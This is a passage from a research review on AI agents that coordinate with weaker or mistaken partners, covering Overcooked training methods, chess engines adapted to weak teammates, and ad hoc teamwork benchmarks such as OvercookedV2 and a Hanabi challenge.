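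The constrained agents were closer to people than the unconstrained agents were on 15 of the 22 features. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the constrained agents 1.62 times and the unconstrained agents 6.12 times. On five features, however, the constraints made the agents less human. People and unconstrained agents left all the controls alone 45% of the time, but constrained agents did so only 31% of the time. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while the constrained agents took 131. The constraints seem to capture how fast people can press a key better than how long they wait before deciding to press it. The pilot included no half-trained networks, so it doesn't show whether those are any less human.

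Simmons and colleagues also trained agents with each kind of partner and compared them in cross-play, a test that pairs agents which weren't trained together. The average scores across four kinds of partner were:

| Training partners | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 250.8 |
| A population of trained partners | 251.7 |
| Fictitious co-play | 244.4 |
| One partner that learned alongside the agent | 227.7 |

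Agents trained with constrained partners did no better or worse than population or fictitious co-play agents when compared on kinds of partner that neither agent had trained with. They were the only agents that scored higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind they had trained with. Simmons and colleagues present this as the agents' main strength, but acknowledge that constrained partners were the hardest for every agent to work with, so switching to any other kind was bound to raise scores. With constrained partners, these agents scored about 21 points more than the fictitious co-play agents, but not detectably more than the population agents.

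Realistic limits have therefore produced an agent only as good as the strongest alternatives. Simmons and colleagues planned a study in which 100 people would each play 20 games with every type of agent. The study would also test whether cross-play ranks agents in the same order as real people do. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

### Recognising a partner's style during play

An agent that has practised with many partners still has to work out which kind it is facing. Recent methods help it more with this, and many also create a wider range of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trained a network on games played by simulated agents, people or both to generate new partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) added a search for generated partners with whom the agent does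 badly. Its agent scored 38% higher with real people than the 2024 paper's agent in the more complex of two kitchens, and about the same in the other.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduced TALENTS, which sorts generated partners into types and tracks which type the current partner resembles:

1. Record games between varied simulated agents.
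2. Train a network to summarize each player's behaviour as a short list of numbers and to predict the player's next actions from it. Group similar lists into clusters, each representing a style of play.
3. Train the agent with partners generated from these clusters, telling it each time which cluster its partner came from.
4. In a game with someone new, compare what each style predicts with what the partner does, and respond to the style that currently fits best.

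The last step uses an algorithm called fixed share. Each of the $K$ styles has a weight $w_c$, and $\ell_c$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that style $c$ gave to the partner's latest action. The agent first updates the weights according to how well each style predicted that action, then shares out a small part $\alpha$ of the total weight equally:

$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c e^{-\eta \ell_c}}{\sum_j w_j e^{-\eta \ell_j}}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

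$\eta$ controls how quickly the weights change. Sharing weight among the styles keeps any style from being ruled out for good, which matters when a partner changes approach. Suppose there are two styles with equal starting weights, $\eta$ is 1, and each action is twice as likely under the partner's actual style as under the other. If the partner switches after 60 actions, an agent that doesn't share weight needs another 61 actions before it favours the new style, while an agent that shares weight with $\alpha = 0.02$ needs six. When the researchers swapped one simulated partner for another halfway through a game, the version without sharing failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

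In a test of TALENTS, 119 people played a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. Each person played for four minutes with TALENTS, with an agent based on the earlier generative method, and with one trained directly on the simulated population. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also rated TALENTS higher than the population-trained agent for fluency and trust. All the agents were slowed to human speed, because people took three or four actions a second in a game that allowed ten.

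TALENTS did worse than the population-trained agent in simulated Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve alone. Many of its generated partners were so weak that the pair rarely finished a soup, which left the agent few successes to learn from. Untrained partners caused the same problem in the landing task. TALENTS also works reliably only with people who play somewhat like the simulated agents it learned from.

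Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, describe a method called IAD that doesn't name the partner's style at all. One part of the agent watches the game and picks one of five or six "skills", and another part chooses the individual moves. In agents built this way, the skills often end up nearly identical. IAD therefore pays the part that chooses moves a bonus for making each skill distinctive:

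$$r_{\text{IAD}} = \text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s, z)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\right).$$

The bonus measures how much the action probabilities under skill $z$ differ from the average over all skills, $\bar\pi$. Its weight shrinks during training, so earning points eventually matters more than being different. The agent practised with 16 self-play partners of varied style and skill.

Ahmad and colleagues compared IAD with HiPT, an earlier two-part agent without this bonus, using a cloned human proxy and then real people. They recruited 30 people, and 24 completed sessions with both agents. The average scores were:

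| Kitchen | HiPT with proxy | IAD with proxy | HiPT with people | IAD with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 149 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 124 | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 97 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 44 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 35 | 20 | 35 |

IAD outscored the other agent in every kitchen when playing with people. The averages imply gains of 30% to 75%, although the paper's text puts them at 22% to 47%, and it reports no significance test. The proxy ranked the two agents correctly each time but predicted their scores poorly. Both agents scored much higher with people than with the proxy in Asymmetric Advantages and much lower in Coordination Ring, so a difference in game length couldn't explain the mismatch.

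### New partners in unfamiliar kitchens

All these agents trained in the kitchens where they were later tested. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues wondered whether self-play would work better if one agent trained in many different kitchens, since it would have to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tested this idea with a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ kitchens. The agent had only played with itself, but it scored higher with real people than population-trained agents did. Training in varied kitchens can apparently provide some of the benefit of training with varied partners.

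Training in varied environments doesn't fully replace practice with varied partners. In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tested agents in a simple game where two players score by meeting at one of two goals. With unfamiliar partners and goal positions, an agent trained by self-play in varied environments earned about half as much as one that had also practised with varied partners, probably because of the private conventions mentioned earlier.

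That paper's method, CECP, trains several self-play agents on generated kitchens and keeps early, middle and late versions of each. It then trains a new agent with these frozen partners, again in varied kitchens. Earlier attempts to vary both partners and kitchens had gone badly. CECP also trains the agent's network to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which it can't do well without anticipating the partner's move. Without this prediction task, cross-play scores fell.

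The agent appears to have learned to adjust to its partner's skill. In one situation, the top pot holds two onions, the nearer right-hand pot holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the top pot and complete that soup itself. This resembles the choice between relying on a partner and playing safe in the earlier 3/7 calculation, but the agent learned it from experience.

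Seventy-three people each played a short game with CECP and five other agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP had never trained in these kitchens, while four of the other agents had trained specifically for them. CECP still earned the highest average score, and people rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

### How the methods compare

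| Method | Human data for training | Shortfalls the practice partners show | Evidence with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human | Half of 12 to 17 games per kitchen | Those in the recordings, without the weakest pairs | 60 people; better than self-play, but not significantly if uncooperative games count |
| Fictitious co-play | None | Low skill and unfamiliar conventions | 114 people; better than three alternatives |
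| Constrained partners | Published measurements of reactions and perception | Slowness and missed changes | No teamwork results; 20 people played alone |
| TALENTS | None | A range of styles and skill levels | 119 people; better than two alternatives |
| IAD | None | A range of styles and skill levels | 24 people; higher averages than one alternative, no significance test |
| CECP | None | Low skill and unfamiliar conventions, in many kitchens | 73 people; better than five alternatives |

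Most of the newer methods use computation instead of human recordings. Carroll and colleagues trained each population agent for 5 to 11 million steps per kitchen, compared with a billion steps per agent for fictitious co-play and three billion for CECP. This substitution makes sense in a simulated kitchen, but it would be harder in a task that has no fast simulator or no agreed score.

The human studies can't be used to rank all the methods because they used different kitchens, game lengths and comparison agents. Fictitious co-play has the clearest record across them, having beaten the agent trained with a model cloned from human play in 2021 and lost to CECP in 2026. Scores can also overstate how well an agent cooperates if its partner has learned to keep out of its way. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which also trains agents with varied suboptimal partners,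 addressed this in a study with 40 people by counting collisions per delivery and asking participants how fluent the teamwork felt.

The practice partners mostly lack skill, speed or a shared convention. Training with hidden preferences adds partners with stubborn habits. None of these methods deliberately includes a partner with a false belief or a lasting inability, though a weak network might behave like one by chance. Frozen partners never learn from the agent, even though Carroll and colleagues had seen people do so within a single game. NestRL, described earlier, trained with partners that respond to their teammate, but those partners were otherwise competent.

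The main results are also averages over all participants. An agent could raise the average by working well with experienced players while doing little for beginners, so these scores don't show which agent would be best for the least skilled players.

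## Is the strongest agent the best partner for a weak one?

An Overcooked score measures the whole team, so we can learn little from it about how an agent affected a weak cook's own play. In chess, we can measure each move a player makes. Strong chess programs, called engines, can estimate the chance of winning from any position, and a move's loss is how much it lowers that chance. If a player with a 60% chance of winning leaves a piece undefended and the chance falls to 45%, the loss is 15 percentage points. Players also have ratings, from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans.

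### Engines that make human mistakes

Studying weak partners this way requires a program that plays like a weak human. The usual approach was to limit how far a strong engine could look ahead. CSSLab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that these engines chose the same move as a human player only 35–40% of the time. They also matched the moves of players rated 1900 better than those of players rated 1100, so they weren't making beginners' mistakes.

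In 2020 the group released Maia, a set of nine chess engines for ratings from 1100 to 1900. Maia uses the design of Leela, a very strong open-source engine that learned by self-play, but each version was trained by behaviour cloning on 12 million games between people of one rating level. The nine versions matched human moves between 46% and 52% of the time, and each was most accurate for players of a different level. When someone made a terrible mistake, such as leaving their queen to be taken, Maia predicted that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Weak players' errors are therefore partly predictable, and a partner can plan for them.

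Later versions of Maia predict human moves better. Maia-2 (2024) covers all the levels with one model that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves in a test where Maia-2 matched 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026) compared Maia-3 with two rivals on fast games from September 2026 and found all three within 0.3 points of each other. But Marcus, who built one of the rivals, reports that Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, so a model can predict moves well and still play better than the people it copies.

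A model that imitates weak players can also be weak for a different reason than they are. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting. Retraining only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. So the low-rated Maia-2 still represents the threat internally but doesn't use it to choose a move, whereas a beginner who makes the same move may never notice the threat and can need different help.

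### Two games for unequal teams

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used the original Maia to test whether the strongest engine makes the best partner. In the games, each side is a team of one strong and one weak engine. The weak engine is usually Maia 1100, which plays like roughly the bottom fifth of players on the website Lichess. The strong engine on the opposing team is a version of Leela rated about 3050.

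In the coin-toss game, a fair coin decides before every move which teammate makes it, and the teammates can't consult. Suppose, for illustration, that a brilliant line gives the team a 70% chance of winning if it follows with one precise move, and 40% otherwise. If Maia finds that move 30% of the time, the team's chance of winning is 70% when the strong engine moves next and 49% when Maia does, or 59.5% on average. A simpler line that gives the team a 62% chance when the strong engine moves next and 60% when Maia does averages 61%. Leela would choose the brilliant line because it evaluates lines as if it will make the next move itself.

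The other game is hand-and-brain chess, which people also play. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides where to move it. Here the strong engine is always the brain. It may name the knight on the basis of one move, and Maia, as the hand, may play a different knight move. Hamade and colleagues cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who has described choosing objectively worse moves as the brain because they suited a weaker hand.

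### Three ways to adapt an engine

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of leader for these teams.

The tree-search engine looks ahead through possible continuations, as Leela does, but it uses Maia to predict moves and evaluate positions. It therefore plans for a game that continues at Maia's level, and it doesn't need a strong engine.

The look-ahead engine works out who might move next. In the coin-toss game, it takes five promising moves and considers the four ways the next two tosses could fall, one for the opponents' reply and one for its own team's next move:

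$$m^* = \arg\max_m \frac{1}{4} \sum_{s \in \{00,01,10,11\}} w(m,s).$$

Each 0 in $s$ stands for a move by a weak engine and each 1 for a move by a strong one, and $w(m,s)$ is the chance of winning after those moves. Calculating it requires modeling all three other players. In hand-and-brain chess, the engine names the piece type with the best average result over the moves Maia is likely to choose with it.

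The retrained engine starts as Leela and trains on 10,000 games in which teams of Leela and Maia play each other, so it learns what a position is worth when it has a weak teammate.

### Better leaders that are worse players

A team's win share counts a win as one and a draw as a half, so 50% means the teams are equal. In the team games below, the weak partner was Maia 1100 and the opposing team was Leela and Maia 1100. The paper gives slightly different figures in different places for two of the hand-and-brain results.

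| Leader | Coin-toss game | Hand-and-brain game | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14.0% |
| Retrained | 55.0% | 55–56% | 12.5% or 4.5%, depending on the team game it trained for |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three adapted engines led their teams to victory over Leela's, although Leela easily beat them in ordinary chess, so greater playing strength can't explain their wins. Being weaker than Leela or more similar to Maia isn't enough to make a leader better either. Maia is as weak and as similar to its partner as a leader could be, and the teams it led lost heavily (last row).

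In hand-and-brain chess, a poor leader was worse than none. Maia scored 40% against Leela's team when it chose its moves with nobody naming the piece, but only 27.5% when a second Maia named the piece. The 40% also shows that Leela's superhuman skill helped little when a weak partner chose the moves.

Hamade and colleagues found the same trade-off between two versions of the retrained engine, one that learned from the moves of both Leela and Maia and one that learned only from Leela's. The Leela-only version was a much stronger player, scoring 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, but a less useful teammate, scoring 52% in the coin-toss game.

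These results compare leaders of teams that include Maia. They don't show that such a team is better than Leela alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, similarly notes that an AI system can improve a person's play without making the pair better than the system alone.

### Helping a partner or tricking an opponent

In the coin-toss game, the look-ahead engine lost an average of 1.37 points on each of its own moves, 0.21 more than the opposing Leela's 1.16. But its Maia partner lost an average of 3.37 points a move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's Maia. The net gain was 0.63 points for every pair of moves, one by the engine and one by Maia.

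Part of that gap comes from the effect on the other team. A leader can leave positions that its own Maia finds easy, or positions that the opposing Maia finds hard. Hamade and colleagues separated helping from tricking by comparing how well each Maia played after a strong engine had moved and after a weak one had. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more when it replied to the look-ahead engine than when it replied to that engine's partner. Helping and tricking also compete. The look-ahead engine helped its own Maia by 1.88 points when Leela made the move in between, but only by 0.61 when the opposing Maia did, probably because it favored setting traps when the opposing Maia was next to move.

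Hamade and colleagues then built a version that could only trick and a version that could only help. The tricking version looked no further than the opponents' reply. The helping version assumed that Leela would always make that reply, so it could not plan to trick anyone. Tricking alone scored 62.5% and helping alone 57.0%, compared with 66.5% for both together.

In hand-and-brain chess, only the look-ahead engine got Maia to play better moves than Maia would have chosen freely, by about 0.3 points a move. The tree-search engine had the highest score but made its own Maia's moves about 0.2 points worse. It seems to have won by leading its opponents to play worse. When it steered Maia to a different piece than Maia would have chosen and Maia played the intended move, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same.

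The 57.0% is a better guide to cooperative work than the 66.5%, because partners sharing a kitchen have no opponent to trick. It is still good evidence that a leader can gain by making a partner's next decision easier, even if this somewhat weakens the leader's own play. The 60% in hand-and-brain chess provides almost no evidence about cooperation.

### What if the partner isn't the expected one?

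The look-ahead engine had an unusual advantage because it used Maia itself as its model of Maia. Hamade and colleagues also paired leaders with partners they weren't designed for. Leaders designed for Maia 1900 still beat Leela's team when the weak engines were Maia 1100, scoring between 51% and 57%. Leaders designed for Maia 1100 lost three of the six match-ups when the weak engines were Maia 1900, with a lowest score of 37.5%.

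Underestimating the weak engines therefore did more harm than overestimating them. Hamade and colleagues suspect that leaders designed for Maia 1100 make bad moves to set traps, which a better player avoids. A leader designed for Maia 1900 only misses some chances. However, this explanation is mostly about opponents. Both teams' weak engines changed together, so the test can't isolate the effect of misjudging a partner.

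A leader has to account for the kinds of mistakes its partner makes, as well as the partner's skill. Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened version of Stockfish, another strong engine, set to play at the same level as Maia 1100. The look-ahead and retrained engines scored only 44% with this partner, which made different mistakes from Maia's.

Players with the same rating also differ from each other. Hamade and colleagues tested the look-ahead engine with models of 23 individual players, but had it plan with the generic Maia closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it did significantly better than Leela with 18 of the 23. In an earlier test with two other players, planning with a model of the actual player raised its score from 57% to 68% with one and from 53% to 66.5% with the other.

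The earlier method for building such individual models needed at least 5,000 games per player, according to *Matilda* (2026), and with about 1,000 games the generic Maia was often better. A newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games from a new player, so much of the benefit of knowing a particular partner may now be available after a few evenings of play. Maia4All starts from models of similar players, which require around 2,500 games each, according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026).

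### Knowing the team or knowing the game

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) tested a different kind of leader, a manager that only chooses between its teammates' suggestions. Maia 1900 and a Leela network of similar strength each proposed a move, and the manager picked one when they disagreed. The opponent was a single engine, so it had no weak partner to trick.

Maia scored 40.0% alone, and Leela scored 35.2%. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored 47.8%. Letting the engine search much deeper raised the team's score only to about 50%, although at its deepest setting the engine would have scored 94.2% alone. The engine judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela would actually be playing. A manager that had never been taught chess and learned only from the results of the team's own games reached 54.4%. It trained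 against the opponent used in the test, so some of its advantage may have come from knowing that opponent.

This advantage disappeared as the teammates became less equal. With a somewhat stronger Leela, the expert manager did better than the trained one, and with much stronger versions, neither manager's team beat Leela alone. When a weak partner doesn't have to take part, it is very hard to find the few moments when they have the better idea.

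A similar problem arises when a strong language model hands an unfinished task to a smaller, cheaper one. *AgentBaton* (2026) examined cases in which the smaller model failed after an early handover but succeeded after a slightly later one. Between those two points, the stronger model had worked out how to convert a confusing coordinate in a data-fitting task, and had located the fault in a compression task but not fixed it. In these cases, the stronger model only had to get past the step at which the smaller one would have failed. *Handoff Debt* (2026) found that coding agents generally needed fewer steps when they received a record of the previous agent's work, but the best kind of record varied by model.

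### Tests with people

Hamade and colleagues used no human players and named experiments with them as the natural next step. Such tests are still scarce. The closest is *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), in which 21 members of a chess club, rated from 400 to 2200, played hand-and-brain chess with Maia 1500 as their partner. The players chose before each move whether to be the hand or the brain, and faced an opponent close to their own rating. The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4.

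The study didn't test an adapted engine or Leela, so it can't show which would be the better partner for a person, but it does show how people react to a partner that makes human mistakes. Participants rated their trust in Maia at 3.0 out of 6 and the team's cohesion at 2.4. Nobody had told them how strong Maia was, and several first assumed it was at least competent. One player lost a knight to an early mistake and then chose roles that limited what Maia could do. Another became convinced that Maia was playing badly on purpose.

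That suspicion is a problem for the adapted engines, which do play worse moves on purpose. Maia can't notice this, so it doesn't lose confidence in its leader. A person might notice and stop following the leader, even though the odd-looking moves were meant to make the game easier for them.

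## What do ad hoc teamwork benchmarks measure?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually compare agents on benchmarks, which are standard tasks with a standard set of simulated partners. A high score shows that an agent works well with those partners. Whether the score also predicts how well the agent would work with someone who makes mistakes depends on which simulated partners the benchmark uses and what they get wrong.

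### One agent, many teams

Ad hoc teamwork means working with unknown teammates without prior coordination. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues set it as a challenge for AI researchers in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). Their opening example is a cyclist badly hurt in a fall in a foreign park. The strangers who run to help all want the same thing, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and some of them share no language. The challenge was to build an agent that could join such a team, for tasks "to which they are all individually capable of contributing as team members".

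Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two agents:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team at random from a pool of possible teammates, accepting only teams whose expected score on the task reaches a minimum, $s_{min}$.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first agent in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second agent.
5. Repeat many times. The agent with the higher total is the better teammate for that pool and those tasks.

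The pool can include a teammate $a$ only if, for every task $d$, some team $B$ that includes $a$ is good enough:

$$E[s(B,d)] \ge s_{min}.$$

This minimum applies to teams, not individuals, so a weak cook can be in the pool if another cook makes up for them. Step 3 may then remove the strong cook and leave the agent with the weak one. The rule excludes only people who couldn't reach the minimum with any teammates from the pool.

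A benchmark's result depends heavily on which partners are in its pool. Suppose a fast agent scores 180 with a skilled partner and 10 with a weak one, while a careful agent scores 150 and 36. If half of the partners are weak, the fast agent has the higher average, 95 to 93. If 60% are weak, the careful agent has the higher average, 81.6 to 78.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that define the field. The teammates haven't coordinated in advance, the agent can't change how its teammates make decisions, and everyone shares a goal, although some may also have private aims. The survey treats zero-shot coordination as a special case in which all players receive identical rewards. In the usual zero-shot test, researchers run the same training method several times and pair agents from separate runs. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination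 Challenge* distinguishes ad hoc teamwork from zero-shot coordination by training method, since ad hoc teammates may come from a different one.

In a zero-shot test, the partner is usually about as able as the agent and differs mainly in its learned habits. Doing well with such partners is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it is weak evidence that the agent can work with someone less able.

### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

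*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that when separately trained agents failed together in Overcooked, it was often because they had ended up in situations they had never practised, rather than because they had learned incompatible conventions.

They illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two numbered bulbs, and whether the number is odd or even depends on the animal. Bob sees the bulb and can always guess correctly by checking whether its number is odd or even, whichever button Alice prefers. Yet agents trained by self-play learned to respond only to the buttons their own partner used and failed with other partners. A Bob who had practised with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

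To test the same idea in the five original kitchens, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by self-play from varied starting points. They repeatedly paired the agents in the second group with each other and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then went back to self-play, starting from situations drawn at random from the saved ones. The agents therefore practised recovering from the confused situations that mismatched pairs create, but they never trained together, so they couldn't develop a shared convention.

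| Kitchen | Ordinary training, with a copy | Ordinary training, with the others | Varied starts, with a copy | Varied starts, with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, even the ordinary agents worked well with strangers. In Forced Coordination, varied starts almost closed the gap between playing with a copy and playing with others. The gap fell by more than half in Counter Circuit, from 104 points to 44, but only from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Their case is weakest for Coordination Ring, where two routes work equally well and the agents need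 to agree on one.

This fault in the benchmark is partly an advantage for studying fallible partners, because people who make mistakes often create unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents Carroll and colleagues released in 2019. When a player left plates on several counters, the agents often stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. An agent that can keep working in a messy kitchen will be more useful to a beginner, even if it has no model of why the plates are there.

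### Partners who lack information

Gessler and colleagues then built new kitchens in which agents do have to communicate. Each cook sees only the nearby squares, the recipe varies, and only a cook close to the recipe display can read it. Delivering the wrong dish costs points. There are three types of kitchen, each in two versions:

- In Grounded Coordination, one cook can see the recipe and the other has to prepare it. The first can pay a small cost to press a button that displays the recipe.
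- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They can use this feedback to work out a set of signals as they play.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback, so a cook has to infer the recipe from what the other puts in the pot.

Self-play agents developed private signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged between 145 and 195 points with copies of themselves, but between −81 and 40 with agents from other training runs. With unfamiliar partners, they either stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Varied starting points no longer solved the problem, and none of the methods tested in 2025 averaged more than 112 points with unfamiliar partners in any of the six kitchens.

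The partner in these kitchens falls short because it lacks information, as people often do. But the agents have trained for this lack of information, so they can learn to look for a signal, while a person who wrongly believes they know the recipe wouldn't.

### Skilled players' conventions in Hanabi

The Hanabi challenge, also from 2025, uses simulated partners modelled on people. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints from a limited supply and try to build five stacks of cards, for up to 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

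The designers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, and trained models to copy the recorded moves. These models were brittle. When each played with copies of itself, the two-player versions scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player versions in 66% and 76%. The designers therefore trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the copied behaviour:

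$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}).$$

The first term rewards good scores. The second measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the original copy's. $\lambda$, which was between 0.1 and 0.3, sets the balance between the two terms. After this training, fewer than 0.4% of games ended with a score of zero. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points with copies of themselves, close to the 23.1 that people averaged.

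The people behind these proxies were very good at the game. The 1,858 two-player games released to researchers average 23.37 points, and the lowest score is 13. The lowest score in the full two-player collection is 1, so none of its games ended in three wrong plays. The players also followed the H-Group conventions, a documented set of techniques for giving and reading hints. The challenge therefore mostly measures how well an agent fits in with skilled players' conventions. It provides little evidence about how well an agent plays with a novice who forgets a hint or plays the wrong card.

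The first agents to take the challenge averaged:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | not tested |
| Trained with a cloned human | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Cloned human improved by self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
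| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Cloned human | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| The proxies with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning, which trains agents to interpret moves without assuming any convention, did best in the two-player game without using human data. Other-Play, which stops agents from making arbitrary choices between equivalent options, often did well but sometimes failed completely. Its median score in the two-player game was 19, well above its mean of 13.91. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, chose each move directly and played only 100 games, while the other agents played 1,000.

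Agents that learned from people could use only the small released sample. When the designers trained an agent with a human model cloned from the full two-player collection, it averaged 22.59, nearly matching the proxies. For these partners, the main obstacle seems to be learning the conventions from few examples. Practising with partners of varied skill didn't teach the fictitious co-play agent what a skilled player means by a hint, although the method had worked well with real people in Overcooked.

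### Language models that write the player

The latest language models have surpassed most of these results. For *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues had models write programs that play the game. Each model had two hours to write a program, watch it play with itself and revise it. The model knew the rules, but it couldn't read the simulator's code, search the internet or test its program with anyone else's. Its instructions were to expect independently written partners and to aim for "competent, convention-robust behavior". The finished program played the test games without help from the language model.

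Chirra and colleagues repeated this six times for each model, with differently worded instructions, and paired programs from separate runs. The table compares the pairs' average scores in the OvercookedV2 kitchens with those of earlier methods.

| Kitchen | Self-play agents with strangers | Best earlier method with strangers | Best coding agent with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 197 (Claude Opus 5) |
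| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 83 | 150 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | 7 | 172 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | 23 | 218 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

These three models and GPT-5.6 Sol each beat every earlier method in all six kitchens. Their programs took complementary roles, signalled their intentions, and changed course when a partner broke an established convention. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to practise with. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, averaged only 8 and 4 in the two kitchens that require new signals.

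Memory of the benchmark probably doesn't explain these scores. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts when asked. In two kitchens designed for the study, its programs averaged 66 and 77 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play agents.

Chirra and colleagues also tested the programs in two-player Hanabi, pairing them with the human proxies and with a bot that hobbyists wrote to follow the basic H-Group conventions. For some tests, they gave the models a written description of those conventions. They built hybrids too, which are neural networks that train by self-play while partly imitating a program's moves.

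| Agent | With the human proxies | With the convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning and Claude Fable 5.1 without the conventions scored almost the same when paired with the proxies, but Fable scored nearly three times as high as off-belief learning when paired with the bot. The proxies and the bot both stand in for people who use H-Group conventions, so even a small change in the partner can lead to very different scores for two agents that look equally good.

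None of these partners was incompetent. Strong models with the same aim wrote the programs used as OvercookedV2 partners, and those models may share assumptions because they learned from similar text. The Hanabi partners were a rule-based bot and proxies for skilled players. A program that detects departures from a convention might cope well with a partner who forgets the convention, but it might also wrongly treat every slip as a new signal. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

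### Partners who can do less

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the partner's ability. Its benchmark, ICRL4AHT, adds four families of scripted cooks to kitchens from OvercookedV2. The least able family contributes very little without help, the next keeps to its own area, the third follows a fixed sequence of jobs, and the most able does whatever seems most useful.

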